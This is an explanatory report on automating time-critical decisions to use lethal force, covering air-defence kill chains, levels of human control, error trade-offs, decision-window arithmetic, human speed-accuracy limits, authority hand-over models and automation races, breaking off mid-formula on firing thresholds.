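# Automation and accepted error in time-critical decisions to use lethal force

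## What is a time-critical lethal decision, and how much time is there?

In automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires at whatever its software has classed as an incoming missile unless the crew stops it, and they may have about ten seconds to do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly British jet less than ten seconds after detecting it, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 article from the US advocacy group ARI.

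A time-critical lethal decision is a choice whether to use a deadly weapon when the chance to act will soon be gone. The decision window is the time between the first usable information about a possible target and the last moment when acting would still help. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. Decision windows range from thousandths of a second to many minutes. When the window is shorter, militaries leave more of the decision to machines and tend to tolerate more mistakes.

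*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented during the Second World War. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, and that these still worked on the same principle as the Mark 56. Decision support systems are newer. They are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which US forces have reportedly used to generate targets in Iran.

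### From detection to attack

An engagement runs through six steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, assess.

In air defence, machines have long done the first two. A radar sends out signals and follows each object from one echo to the next, which gives its position, course and speed. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets this way and engage more than 36 of them at once.

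Identification is harder. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends a ship at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its present path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a preset band. An object that passes all three tests is probably dangerous, but none of them establishes what it is. Larger systems often add "identification friend or foe", a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In practice it can confirm only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged that the equipment had performed very poorly in Iraq. Crews also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the system has zones in which it can fire safely. People can contribute most during identification,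 because they may know things that the radar cannot detect, such as which flights are due.

Deciding means choosing whether to fire and which target to engage first, and machines apply preset rules here too. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and whether it warrants an interceptor. Firing then follows quickly. The British Rapier system, for example, takes six seconds from detection to launch.

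Assessment means checking whether the weapon hit and whether anything still needs to be shot at. Under attack, there may be no time to wait for the result. American warships typically fire at least two interceptors at a single incoming threat to raise the odds of a hit (The War Zone, *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*).

Automation goes furthest on armoured vehicles. An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fires something at it before it arrives. SIPRI examined 17 models, and every one could detect, identify, track and select its target without a person, because the time available is far too short for anyone to authorise or supervise the shot. The crew makes its decision earlier, when it switches the system on. These systems can miss. The US Army began testing Israel's Trophy system on the M1A2 SEPv3 Abrams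 tank in fiscal year 2021. Trophy intercepted most of the incoming threats in basic range conditions, according to the preliminary analysis in *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank with Trophy*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

### Levels of automation

Engineers describe how much of a decision the machine takes with a ten-step scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In plain words the levels are:

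1. The machine gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The machine lists all the options.
3. The machine narrows the list to a few.
4. The machine recommends one option.
5. The machine recommends one option and carries it out if the person agrees.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then tells the person.
8. The machine acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
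9. The machine acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. The machine decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

At Level 5, human approval (often called "human in the loop"), the machine acts only after a person agrees. At Level 6, human veto (often called "human on the loop"), the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Patriot offers both. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in its automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it, as the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

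Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, and on a quiet day the crew's work may look much the same under either. But if the crew does nothing, because they have frozen or are watching another screen, the system fires at level 6 and not at level 5.

Navies and armies tend to reserve human veto, in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it, for decisions that allow the least time. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which links a warship's radars and missiles, uses its fully automatic mode only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally operate under human veto because they are the last line of defence, but the rules are mostly secret. Active protection systems belong at level 7 or above, because the crew can shut the system down but cannot review a particular shot before it is fired.

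A single number for a weapon's level of automation can mislead, because the weapon may automate some steps more than others. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's radar and software detect and classify the object, and the system waits for a person only at the point of firing, so the operator is approving an engagement based on the machine's classification. The level also describes how the system is designed to be used, and a crew may fall short of that. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A rating of level 5 or 6 therefore does not establish whether a person has meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must understand, direct and answer for a use of force.

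### Two kinds of error

A crew can make two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is an attack on something that should not have been attacked, such as an airliner, a school or a friendly aircraft. A missed threat is a real attacker or lawful target that nobody engaged in time.

Reducing the number of friendly or civilian aircraft fired on usually increases the number of missiles missed, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar follows 1,000 objects, of which 10 are missiles and 990 are friendly or civilian aircraft, and software gives each a threat score. With a low threshold for firing, the system fires at 9 of the missiles and 20 of the aircraft. With a higher threshold, it fires at 7 missiles and 2 aircraft. The higher threshold spares 18 aircraft but lets two more missiles through. It also looks better or worse depending on the denominator, because the two aircraft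 are 0.2% of all the aircraft tracked but 22% of the objects fired at.

Moving the threshold for firing reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. A sharper radar picture, a working transponder or another half minute of watching may make it easier to tell missiles from aircraft. A short decision window rules out the extra half minute, which is one reason why errors are more common under time pressure.

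Militaries do trade some protection for a lower risk of wrongful engagement, sometimes in the design of a weapon. Phalanx engages ships and boats as well as missiles, while its land-based version engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risks of wrongful engagement and of harm to bystanders on land. The preset speed band involves a similar trade, since a narrower band spares more harmless objects but lets through any missile or drone that flies outside it.

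Sometimes orders determine whether a unit has time to fire. After a Patriot unit shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred the units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask. Hawley concluded that the order "took Patriot out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

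The right balance depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited a heavy missile attack. The actual war involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. Even a very small chance of misidentifying an aircraft adds up over that many flights.

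Active protection systems can also hurt bystanders, even when they pick the right target. Most of those under development in the 2010s used explosive rounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, warned that crews might have to switch the system off near their own infantry or in towns. This would make people outside the vehicle safer but put those inside at greater risk.

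### How long the windows are

For a defender under missile attack, the window follows from distance and speed. Take a missile that approaches at speed *v* and first appears on radar at distance *D*. If an interceptor flying at speed *u* must meet it no nearer than distance *d*, the last useful moment to launch comes this long after detection:

window = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u*

In an invented example, radar detects a missile flying at 300 metres a second when it is 24 kilometres away. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second must meet it at least 3 kilometres out, so the defender has about 67 seconds between detection and the latest possible launch. If the radar detects the same missile at 12 kilometres, the defender has about 27 seconds. Halving the detection distance therefore removes 60% of the time available for tracking, identification and the decision to fire.

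Late detection is a problem at sea. In early 2024 a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, and the ship resorted to its close-in gun. It remained unclear why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) raises the possibility that it flew low over the water, where a ship may not detect it until it is well inside the range of those weapons.

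Published figures for decision windows don't all cover the same interval. Two American destroyer captains who faced Houthi ballistic missiles gave similar numbers, but both spoke in interviews and neither cited a log. In a CBS programme reproduced in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason separated how long his crew can see a missile from the much shorter time he has to decide. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reported that Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney was describing the whole sequence "from start to finish". In that time, his crew had to check that the missile was inbound and within reach, and that nobody was out on deck.

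Systems that protect vehicles are usually described by their reaction time, because it determines the shortest range at which they can stop an attack. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can intercept a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in 0.5 milliseconds needs only 10 metres. Defence against rockets and mortars allows slightly more time, and a person may still be involved. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes an operator who certifies the target before the gun fires.

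Estimates of how long a US president would have to respond to a nuclear warning depend on which steps they include. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimate of the time to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, counts only the time for weighing options, which it puts at two to three minutes at best. Before either period begins, a warning team in Colorado has to judge whether the attack is real, a step that Welna (2017) described for American public radio.

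| Decision | Time available | What sets the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a vehicle from rockets and anti-tank missiles | System reaction time of 0.5 to 300 milliseconds | Flight of the projectile | Congressional Research Service |
| Stopping rockets and mortar shells | Seconds from detection to interception | Flight of the projectile | ARI |
| Defending a ship from ballistic missiles | Missile in view for 1 to 2 minutes, with 9 to 15 seconds for the captain's decision; 9 to 20 seconds for the whole response in another captain's account | Flight of the missile and range of the radar | Rev; Nieberg |
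| Area air defence from the ground | 6 seconds from detection to launch (Rapier); under 10 seconds from detection to impact (Patriot, one case) | Flight of the threat and speed of the system | SIPRI; ARI |
| Attacking a moving target | 5 to 10 minutes between the sighting of a Houthi reconnaissance drone and a missile launch | Movement of the target, and the attacker's willingness to let it go | Rev |
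| Planned strike on a fixed target | No physical deadline; ARI proposes a minimum of 5 seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack | The attacker's own schedule | ARI |
| Responding to a nuclear warning | 3 minutes to judge whether the attack is real; under 10 minutes for the president | Flight of the missiles, and a policy of being able to launch before they land | Welna; Congressional Research Service |

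The figure for moving targets comes from an American admiral defending against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. He noticed that missiles tended to follow five or ten minutes after a drone appeared, and inferred that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. This interval is a rough estimate of one attacker's pace, and other forces may be faster or slower.

### Imposed and chosen time pressure

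The third column of the table mixes two kinds of deadline. An imposed window is set by physics. An incoming rocket will arrive at a certain moment, and no order can postpone it. ARI describes such windows as "a function of physics, not doctrine", and exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions from its proposed five-second minimum. A chosen window comes from the pace at which a military decides to operate. A building on a target list will usually still be there in an hour. If an officer has only seconds to review the strike, that is because of how many strikes the military planned for the day and how many people it assigned to check them.

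Whether a decision is time-critical depends on what happens if the person waits. If a destroyer's crew waits to fire, the missile may hit the ship, whereas waiting during a planned bombing campaign means the target list takes longer to finish. A commander can have sound reasons for a fast pace, such as destroying launchers before they fire again, and delay can then lead to deaths too. But the campaign can still be slowed, and somebody has considered, or should have considered, the consequences of slowing it.

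Some time limits are set partly by circumstances and partly by choice. A moving vehicle may disappear into a town, which limits the time for attacking it, but the attacker can often let it go and look for it again. Nuclear warning is also a mix, with more at stake. Missiles take about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the other side of the world and 15 from submarines nearby, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, and no policy can change that. But the president has only a few minutes to decide partly because the United States keeps open the option to launch its land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The Congressional Research Service notes that bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and that missiles on submarines might survive, so a president could decide to delay the response. Waiting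 would give more time to understand events and lower the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes, but if the alarm were real, the warheads would land before the United States responded, with catastrophic results.

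## When does a shorter decision window favour the machine?

A machine can be the better choice for an urgent decision even if a person with plenty of time would be more accurate. The comparison depends on how accurate the person is in the time available. In air defence, a few distances and speeds determine that time.

### The time budget

A crew can't spend the whole decision window deciding. The radar needs several echoes before it has a reliable track, and the launcher takes time to respond. Taking those delays off the window, as the earlier formula gives it, leaves

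time to decide = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − tracking time − interceptor flight time

where *D*, *d* and *v* are the detection distance, the nearest useful interception and the missile's speed, as before.

In an invented example, radar detects a missile 25 km away, and an interceptor must hit it at least 2 km out, so the missile has 23 km to cover. Tracking and preparing to launch take 8 seconds, and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to fly 2 km, for a total of 11 seconds. At 290 metres a second, the missile covers the 23 km in 79 seconds, which leaves the crew about 68 seconds to decide. At 900 metres a second, it takes under 26 seconds, and the crew has about 15.

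The second missile is about three times as fast, but the crew has less than a quarter as much time to decide, because the overhead stays the same. The overhead takes up 14% of the slower missile's flight and 43% of the faster one's. At about 2,100 metres a second, the overhead would take up the whole flight.

Overheads of this size are plausible. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of 10 seconds in its textbook examples, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumes 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. Neither figure includes the interceptor's flight time.

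In Boord and Hoffman's examples, radar detects a missile 56 km away and the defender fires 10 seconds later. If the missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound, they meet about 26 km out. They meet about 11 km out if only the missile flies at three times the speed of sound, and 39 km out if only the interceptor does.

Intercepting a missile farther away leaves time for a second attempt if the first interceptor misses. In the invented example, a crew facing the faster missile can take 15 seconds to decide only if it relies on a single launch. Seeing the first interceptor miss and then firing another would take about 10 of those seconds, leaving about 5 for the decision. Firing two interceptors at once, as American warships typically do, saves that time but uses more interceptors.

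Attackers can also shorten the window by delaying detection. A missile that flies low stays hidden behind the curve of the earth for longer, and one that reflects less radar energy is harder to detect. Both are difficult to counter, because seeing low-flying missiles twice as far away requires raising the radar to four times its height, and doubling a radar's detection range takes 16 times the power. A US Navy research notice, reposted as HigherGov's *Extending the Surveillance Horizon*, estimates that ships have several minutes to respond to a hypersonic weapon on a ballistic path. A low-flying one may hit the ship as little as 10 seconds after it rises above the radar horizon, which would leave a crew with 11 seconds of overhead no time to decide.

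In 1993 Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control "essential to shorten reaction time" against sea-skimming missiles. Another remedy, which the Navy notice also discusses, is to put a radar on an aircraft. The radar could detect the missile sooner and give the crew back some of the lost time.

### Why hurried people make more mistakes

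Psychologists call the link between haste and error the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration involving choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer. He grouped the answers by response time and found that accuracy varied systematically with it.

Most researchers now explain the trade-off by the gradual accumulation of evidence. Each glance at a noisy picture slightly favours one answer or the other. A person keeps looking until the balance of evidence reaches a threshold, and then responds. A lower threshold produces a faster answer, but a short run of misleading glances is more likely to reach it before other glances cancel them out. The statistician Abraham Wald had developed a similar procedure for problems such as whether to reject a batch of products, in which an inspector checks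 one item at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Guessing explains only part of why hurried people make more errors. In an experiment that Heitz describes, Swensson asked people which of two rectangles was longer and set aside the answers that looked like guesses. When the rectangles were hard to tell apart, the accuracy of the remaining answers still varied with the time taken. In 1973 Reed prevented fast guesses by letting people answer only on a signal, and got the same result. Training might stop an air defence crew from guessing, but it could not supply evidence that the crew had not yet seen.

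Researchers commonly fit the results with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens out. Its three parameters are the time people need before they do better than chance, the rate at which they improve after that, and the highest accuracy they reach. Heitz and Engle, for example, gave people between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters. People with high and low working memory started at about chance and seemed to approach the same maximum, but those with high working memory improved faster. Two crews that perform equally well in an unhurried exercise might therefore perform very differently when given only 15 seconds.

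Laboratory deadlines are often shorter than a second, and missile crews may have much longer, but studies with longer limits also find that time pressure reduces accuracy. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) reports that visual search experiments, including simulated X-ray screening, have consistently found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023), people solved abstract visual puzzles with no time limit, in 20 minutes or in 10. They were less accurate with the 20-minute limit than with none, although most of them could finish comfortably in that time. Accuracy was lower still with 10 minutes, but the further drop was not statistically significant. Knowing that there is a deadline may therefore cause some of the loss of accuracy.

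In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025), people who took longer on average were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. But *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy* (2019) compared each person's fast and slow answers and found that the slow ones tended to be less accurate. The relationship was negative in 81 of 102 blocks of human trials. This is probably because people spend longest on the hardest cases. So a careful crew may be more accurate overall than a hasty one and still be least reliable on the decisions that take it longest.

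### The break-even point

Suppose an air-defence crew's accuracy follows this invented curve:

accuracy = 0.98 − 0.48 · exp(−(*t* − 3) / 8)

Here *t* is the time to decide in seconds, and exp is the exponential function. After 3 seconds the crew is still guessing and is right 50% of the time. From then on, the gap between its accuracy and its maximum of 98% shrinks by about 63% every 8 seconds. A machine, also hypothetical, is right 92% of the time and answers almost at once.

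| Time to decide | Crew is right | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 61% | 92% |
| 10 seconds | 78% | 92% |
| 15 seconds (fast missile) | 87% | 92% |
| 20 seconds | 92% | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 96% | 92% |
| 68 seconds (slow missile) | 98% | 92% |

The crew and the machine do equally well when 0.48 · exp(−(*t* − 3) / 8) equals 0.06, which gives *t* = 3 + 8 · ln 8, or just under 20 seconds. With the distances and overhead above, that corresponds to a missile flying at about 750 metres a second. The machine does better against faster missiles and the crew against slower ones.

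Suppose the navy always gives the decision to the crew or the machine, whichever is more accurate. Against the slow missile the crew decides, and 2% of all identifications are wrong. Against the fast missile the machine decides, and 8% are wrong. The accepted error rate has quadrupled, although the machine is no better than it was. The navy was still right to hand over the decision, because the crew would have got 13% wrong. Its commanders could truthfully report that automation had reduced the error rate from 13% to 8%, even though the rate was only 2% against slower missiles.

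A claim that a machine is more accurate than a person is therefore incomplete without the time the person had to decide. If the navy used the same machine for a planned strike, where a person could take a minute, the error rate would rise from 2% to 8%.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the invented constants. If the crew gathered evidence four times as fast, changing the 8 in the curve to a 2, they would break even after about 7 seconds and do better than the machine even against the fast missile. If the 8 were a 20, the machine would do better whenever the crew had less than about 45 seconds. Raising the machine's accuracy to 97% would move the break-even point to 34 seconds, and a machine that was right more than 98% of the time would always do better than the crew.

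To use this reasoning, a military has to measure the crew and the machine in the conditions where they will fight. ARI warns that machine-learning systems can lose accuracy rapidly and unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data, and that operators can't be relied on to notice at the time. If the machine's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% in the field, the break-even point would drop to about 13 seconds. The crew would then be the better judge of the fast missile, but the machine might stay in use because it had tested well.

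### Costs, checks and several targets at once

A single accuracy figure gives all mistakes equal weight. At the break-even point, the crew and the machine each get 8 of every 100 identifications wrong. Suppose the crew's 8 errors are 6 missed threats and 2 wrongful engagements, and the machine's are 2 missed threats and 6 wrongful engagements. Whether the crew or the machine should decide then depends on how harmful a missile hitting the ship is compared with shooting down an airliner. Engineers can change the machine's mix of errors by moving its threshold for firing.

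Danger may also change which errors people make. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (2019), participants had to shoot if an opponent drew a gun and hold fire if he drew a phone. Under threat of an electric shock, they shot faster and more accurately at opponents with guns, but in the larger of the two experiments they also shot more opponents with phones. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) tested military personnel. The threat of a shock made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but didn't make them worse at telling friend from foe, whereas unclear images did. Threatening people with a shock differs from giving them less time, so neither result can be applied directly to the curve, but a frightened crew may make different mistakes from a calm crew with the same number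 of seconds.

If the ship fires only when both the crew and the machine identify a missile, it will fire at fewer aircraft but fail to engage more missiles. Suppose the invented accuracy figures apply equally to missiles and aircraft. With 15 seconds to decide, the machine mistakes 8% of aircraft for missiles and the crew mistakes 13%. If their errors are independent, both mistake only about 1% of aircraft for missiles (0.08 × 0.13). But either can wrongly prevent the ship from firing, so it fails to engage 20% of real missiles (1 − 0.92 × 0.87). With 68 seconds, the ship would fire at about 0.2% of aircraft and fail to engage 10% of missiles.

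The gain disappears if the crew and the machine make the same mistakes. A crew that sees only the machine's label for an object has little basis for disagreeing with it. If the crew agreed every time the machine was wrong, the ship would still fire at 8% of aircraft, after spending up to 15 seconds on the check. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes this point about software-generated target lists, arguing that reviewers can catch obvious errors but can't go through all the intelligence behind each target at the speed of the operation. If they merely sign off, the review adds delay but no protection. Experiments are needed to measure how often people go along with wrong advice.

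So far the crew has faced only one missile. Suppose several arrive together and a single operator considers them one at a time. With three slow missiles, the operator has about 23 seconds for each and is right 94% of the time, which is still better than the machine. With four, the operator has 17 seconds for each and is right 90% of the time, so the machine is better even though the missiles are slow. With two fast missiles, the operator has 7 seconds for each and is right only 70% of the time.

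Boord and Hoffman write that the worst case for the defender's timeline is missiles arriving at the same moment from different directions. Radar may not detect them all at the same time, and a launcher usually fires only one interceptor at a time, so the defender spends part of the window waiting for the launcher.

The operator may not divide the time evenly, either. Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, had 24 people look for a letter in one display and then in another. Without a time limit, the two searches together took about 6 seconds on average. As the researchers tightened the limit, accuracy barely fell in the first search but dropped steeply in the second. People could abandon the first search to save time for the second, but did so in only 1 or 2% of trials. The two letters were worth the same number of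 points, but in a missile attack the second object may be more dangerous, and an operator who behaved the same way would reach it too late.

### Who should hold authority?

In the break-even example, either the crew or the machine makes each decision alone. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the Japanese systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki considers whether authority should pass from one to the other as time runs out. He studied whether a pilot should abandon a take-off after an engine-failure alert, a civilian decision with an even shorter window.

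Each take-off has a decision speed, known as V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. But the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start closing the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. In the original paper, published in 2000, Inagaki noted that aircraft were reported to overrun the runway every year because of unnecessary attempts to stop.

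Inagaki built a probability model in which the sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and a wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the circumstances. He then compared the expected losses after an alert if the pilot decided and if the computer did. He proved that neither should always have authority:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
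- Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

Well below V1, the pilot can take a moment to consider whether the alert is false and still stop the aircraft safely, but near V1 hesitating is a mistake because there may soon be too little runway left. The model leads to much the same conclusion as the break-even example, but it also accounts for how serious the different errors are.

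Inagaki also proved that the pilot could keep authority at all times only if the display showed which action to take. The usual display reads "Engine failure", and the pilot has to remember that this means stop before V1 and continue the takeoff after it. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. In later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone did not make people as accurate as a system that passed authority between the person and the computer.

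Someone or something still has to switch control to the machine, and a busy person may do it badly. In laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews, Harris and colleagues found that when the workload changed abruptly, letting people turn on the automation could work less well than letting the computer do it. Tired people were also less likely to turn it on when they should have. Other experiments favoured leaving the choice to the person. The Aegis system on American warships uses a small set of rules to choose among three modes. In the first, the operator controls everything. In the second, the weapon process is automatic, but a person must press the fire button. In the third, the system defends the ship without waiting for a person to act.

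In some combat aircraft, the computer warns the pilot to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It takes over and flies the aircraft clear only if the pilot doesn't respond. This is human veto, level 6 on the automation scale.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a similar choice for cars: should a computer warn a driver who hasn't braked, or apply the brakes itself? A warning prevents a crash only if three things happen, so its chance of success is

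P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last term, the driver's response. With invented probabilities of 95%, 98% and 70% for the three terms, a warning would prevent 65% of crashes and automatic braking would prevent 93%. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the failures are independent, which is an assumption of the model.

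False alarms are equally common whether the car's computer warns the driver or brakes by itself, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but a warned driver would then have less time to react. Weapon designers have the same problem, because waiting for a few more radar echoes may improve the machine's identification but leaves the crew less time.

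Longer windows don't always make it safe to leave the final choice to people. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course. It gives this advice 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds, but they can overrule it. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) recounts how two aircraft collided over southern Germany in July 2002 after the systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. Each crew's choice was safe only if it fitted the other's, and the crew told to climb had overruled the systems coordinating them.

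Machine authority is easier to justify in aviation than in air defence. Engineers can calculate V1 before a take-off, and nobody is trying to deceive the engine sensor. An attacker can try to make a missile look harmless, and may change methods once the defender's rules become predictable. A wrongful engagement may also kill people who never accepted the risk and have no part in the decision. These differences don't invalidate Inagaki's method, but a military would need different probabilities and losses, some of them much harder to estimate.

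### Competition for speed

The attacker chooses how fast its missiles fly, which affects how long the defender has to decide. A country that builds faster missiles can therefore shorten its opponent's decision window past the break-even point and push it to automate. The opponent can do the same. If both countries start with slow missiles and crews that are wrong 2% of the time, both may end up with fast missiles and machines that are wrong 8% of the time.

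The same pressure applies to decisions about attack. Military writers often describe combat as a contest to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. ARI accepts that the faster side has a structural advantage, even though it proposes the five-second minimum. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that if a person has to decide, the whole cycle still runs at human speed, however much software speeds up observation and analysis, and that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

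An invented game shows how this can trap both sides. Each pair of numbers gives a country's own result first and its opponent's second, and higher is better.

| | Opponent keeps people deciding | Opponent automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Country automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The country gains a point by automating, whatever the opponent does. The same is true for the opponent, so both automate and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if neither had automated. This can happen even if neither side wants automated warfare and each only suspects that the other has automated.

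This result depends on the payoffs, however. If accidents outweighed the advantage of automating alone, so that it was worth only 2.5 instead of 4, a country would do best to hold back as long as it expected its opponent to do the same. Much of the argument about a race is about which of these games countries are playing. Those who favour speed tend to assume that the side that automates first gains a large advantage, while their critics think accidents would cancel much of it.

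The best evidence in The Cipher Brief for a large machine advantage comes from cyber defence. Attackers once took about a year on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw, and in 2026 they took less than a day, so a defender who waits for someone to approve each repair may be too late. The article treats lethal force as a harder case because a mistaken strike, unlike most mistaken repairs, can't be reversed. It also warns that militaries haven't yet gathered the evidence needed to trust most of the autonomous systems they are considering.

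One reason to expect both sides to become less safe is that errors accumulate over many decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side makes 20 urgent identifications during a crisis, and that errors are independent. If each identification has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 55% chance of at least one error among the 40. If each has an 8% chance, that rises to 96%. An error by one side can also prompt the other's next decision, since a ship that shoots down a friendly or neutral aircraft may appear to be starting an attack. If machines make the decisions on both sides, people have less time to recognise the mistake and intervene.

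CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a widespread worry about such "flash wars", but it is summarising other people's predictions, not observed conflicts. Some evidence comes from a wargame in which RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that players' deliberate actions escalated the conflict in ways they hadn't intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. One wargame can't establish how often speed would cause escalation in a real crisis, because the result depends on the scenario and on what the designers assumed about the machines.

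A country has less reason to let a machine respond to an ambiguous warning if it is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several risks to stability between nuclear powers, but argues that AI's effect depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. He also thinks people may become less likely to trust machines too much as they gain experience with them. His argument concerns national nuclear forces. A single ship can't count on surviving the first hit, so its crew would still have reason to automate its close-in defences even if nuclear deterrence were perfectly stable.

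## How is an acceptable error rate set, and why does it rise when time is short?

A ship's crew can err by shooting down an airliner or by letting a missile through, and few people would call these mistakes equally bad. How sure the crew should be before it fires depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell targets from harmless look-alikes when the evidence is unclear, turns that judgement into a threshold for firing.

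### The threshold for firing

Let *p* be the probability that a contact, meaning an object on the radar, is hostile. C_FA is the cost of a wrongful engagement (a "false alarm") and C_M is the cost of a missed threat. If the crew fires, it makes a mistake only when the contact is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · C_FA. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* · C_M. Firing costs less when

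*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other. If a miss and a wrongful engagement are equally bad, the crew should fire at anything more than 50% likely to be hostile. If a miss is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, and if a wrongful engagement is nine times worse, it rises to 90%. The same formula applies to decisions outside weapons use, and Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use it as a baseline in fields such as fraud detection and medicine.

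A 10% threshold means firing even at contacts that only just reach it, nine in ten of which are harmless. If the harms of a wrongful engagement and a missed threat have been weighted correctly, stopping the tenth contact means accepting those wrongful engagements.

The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heartbeat, gives a version without that assumption:

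threshold = (C_FA − C_hold) / ((C_FA − C_hold) + (C_M − C_hit))

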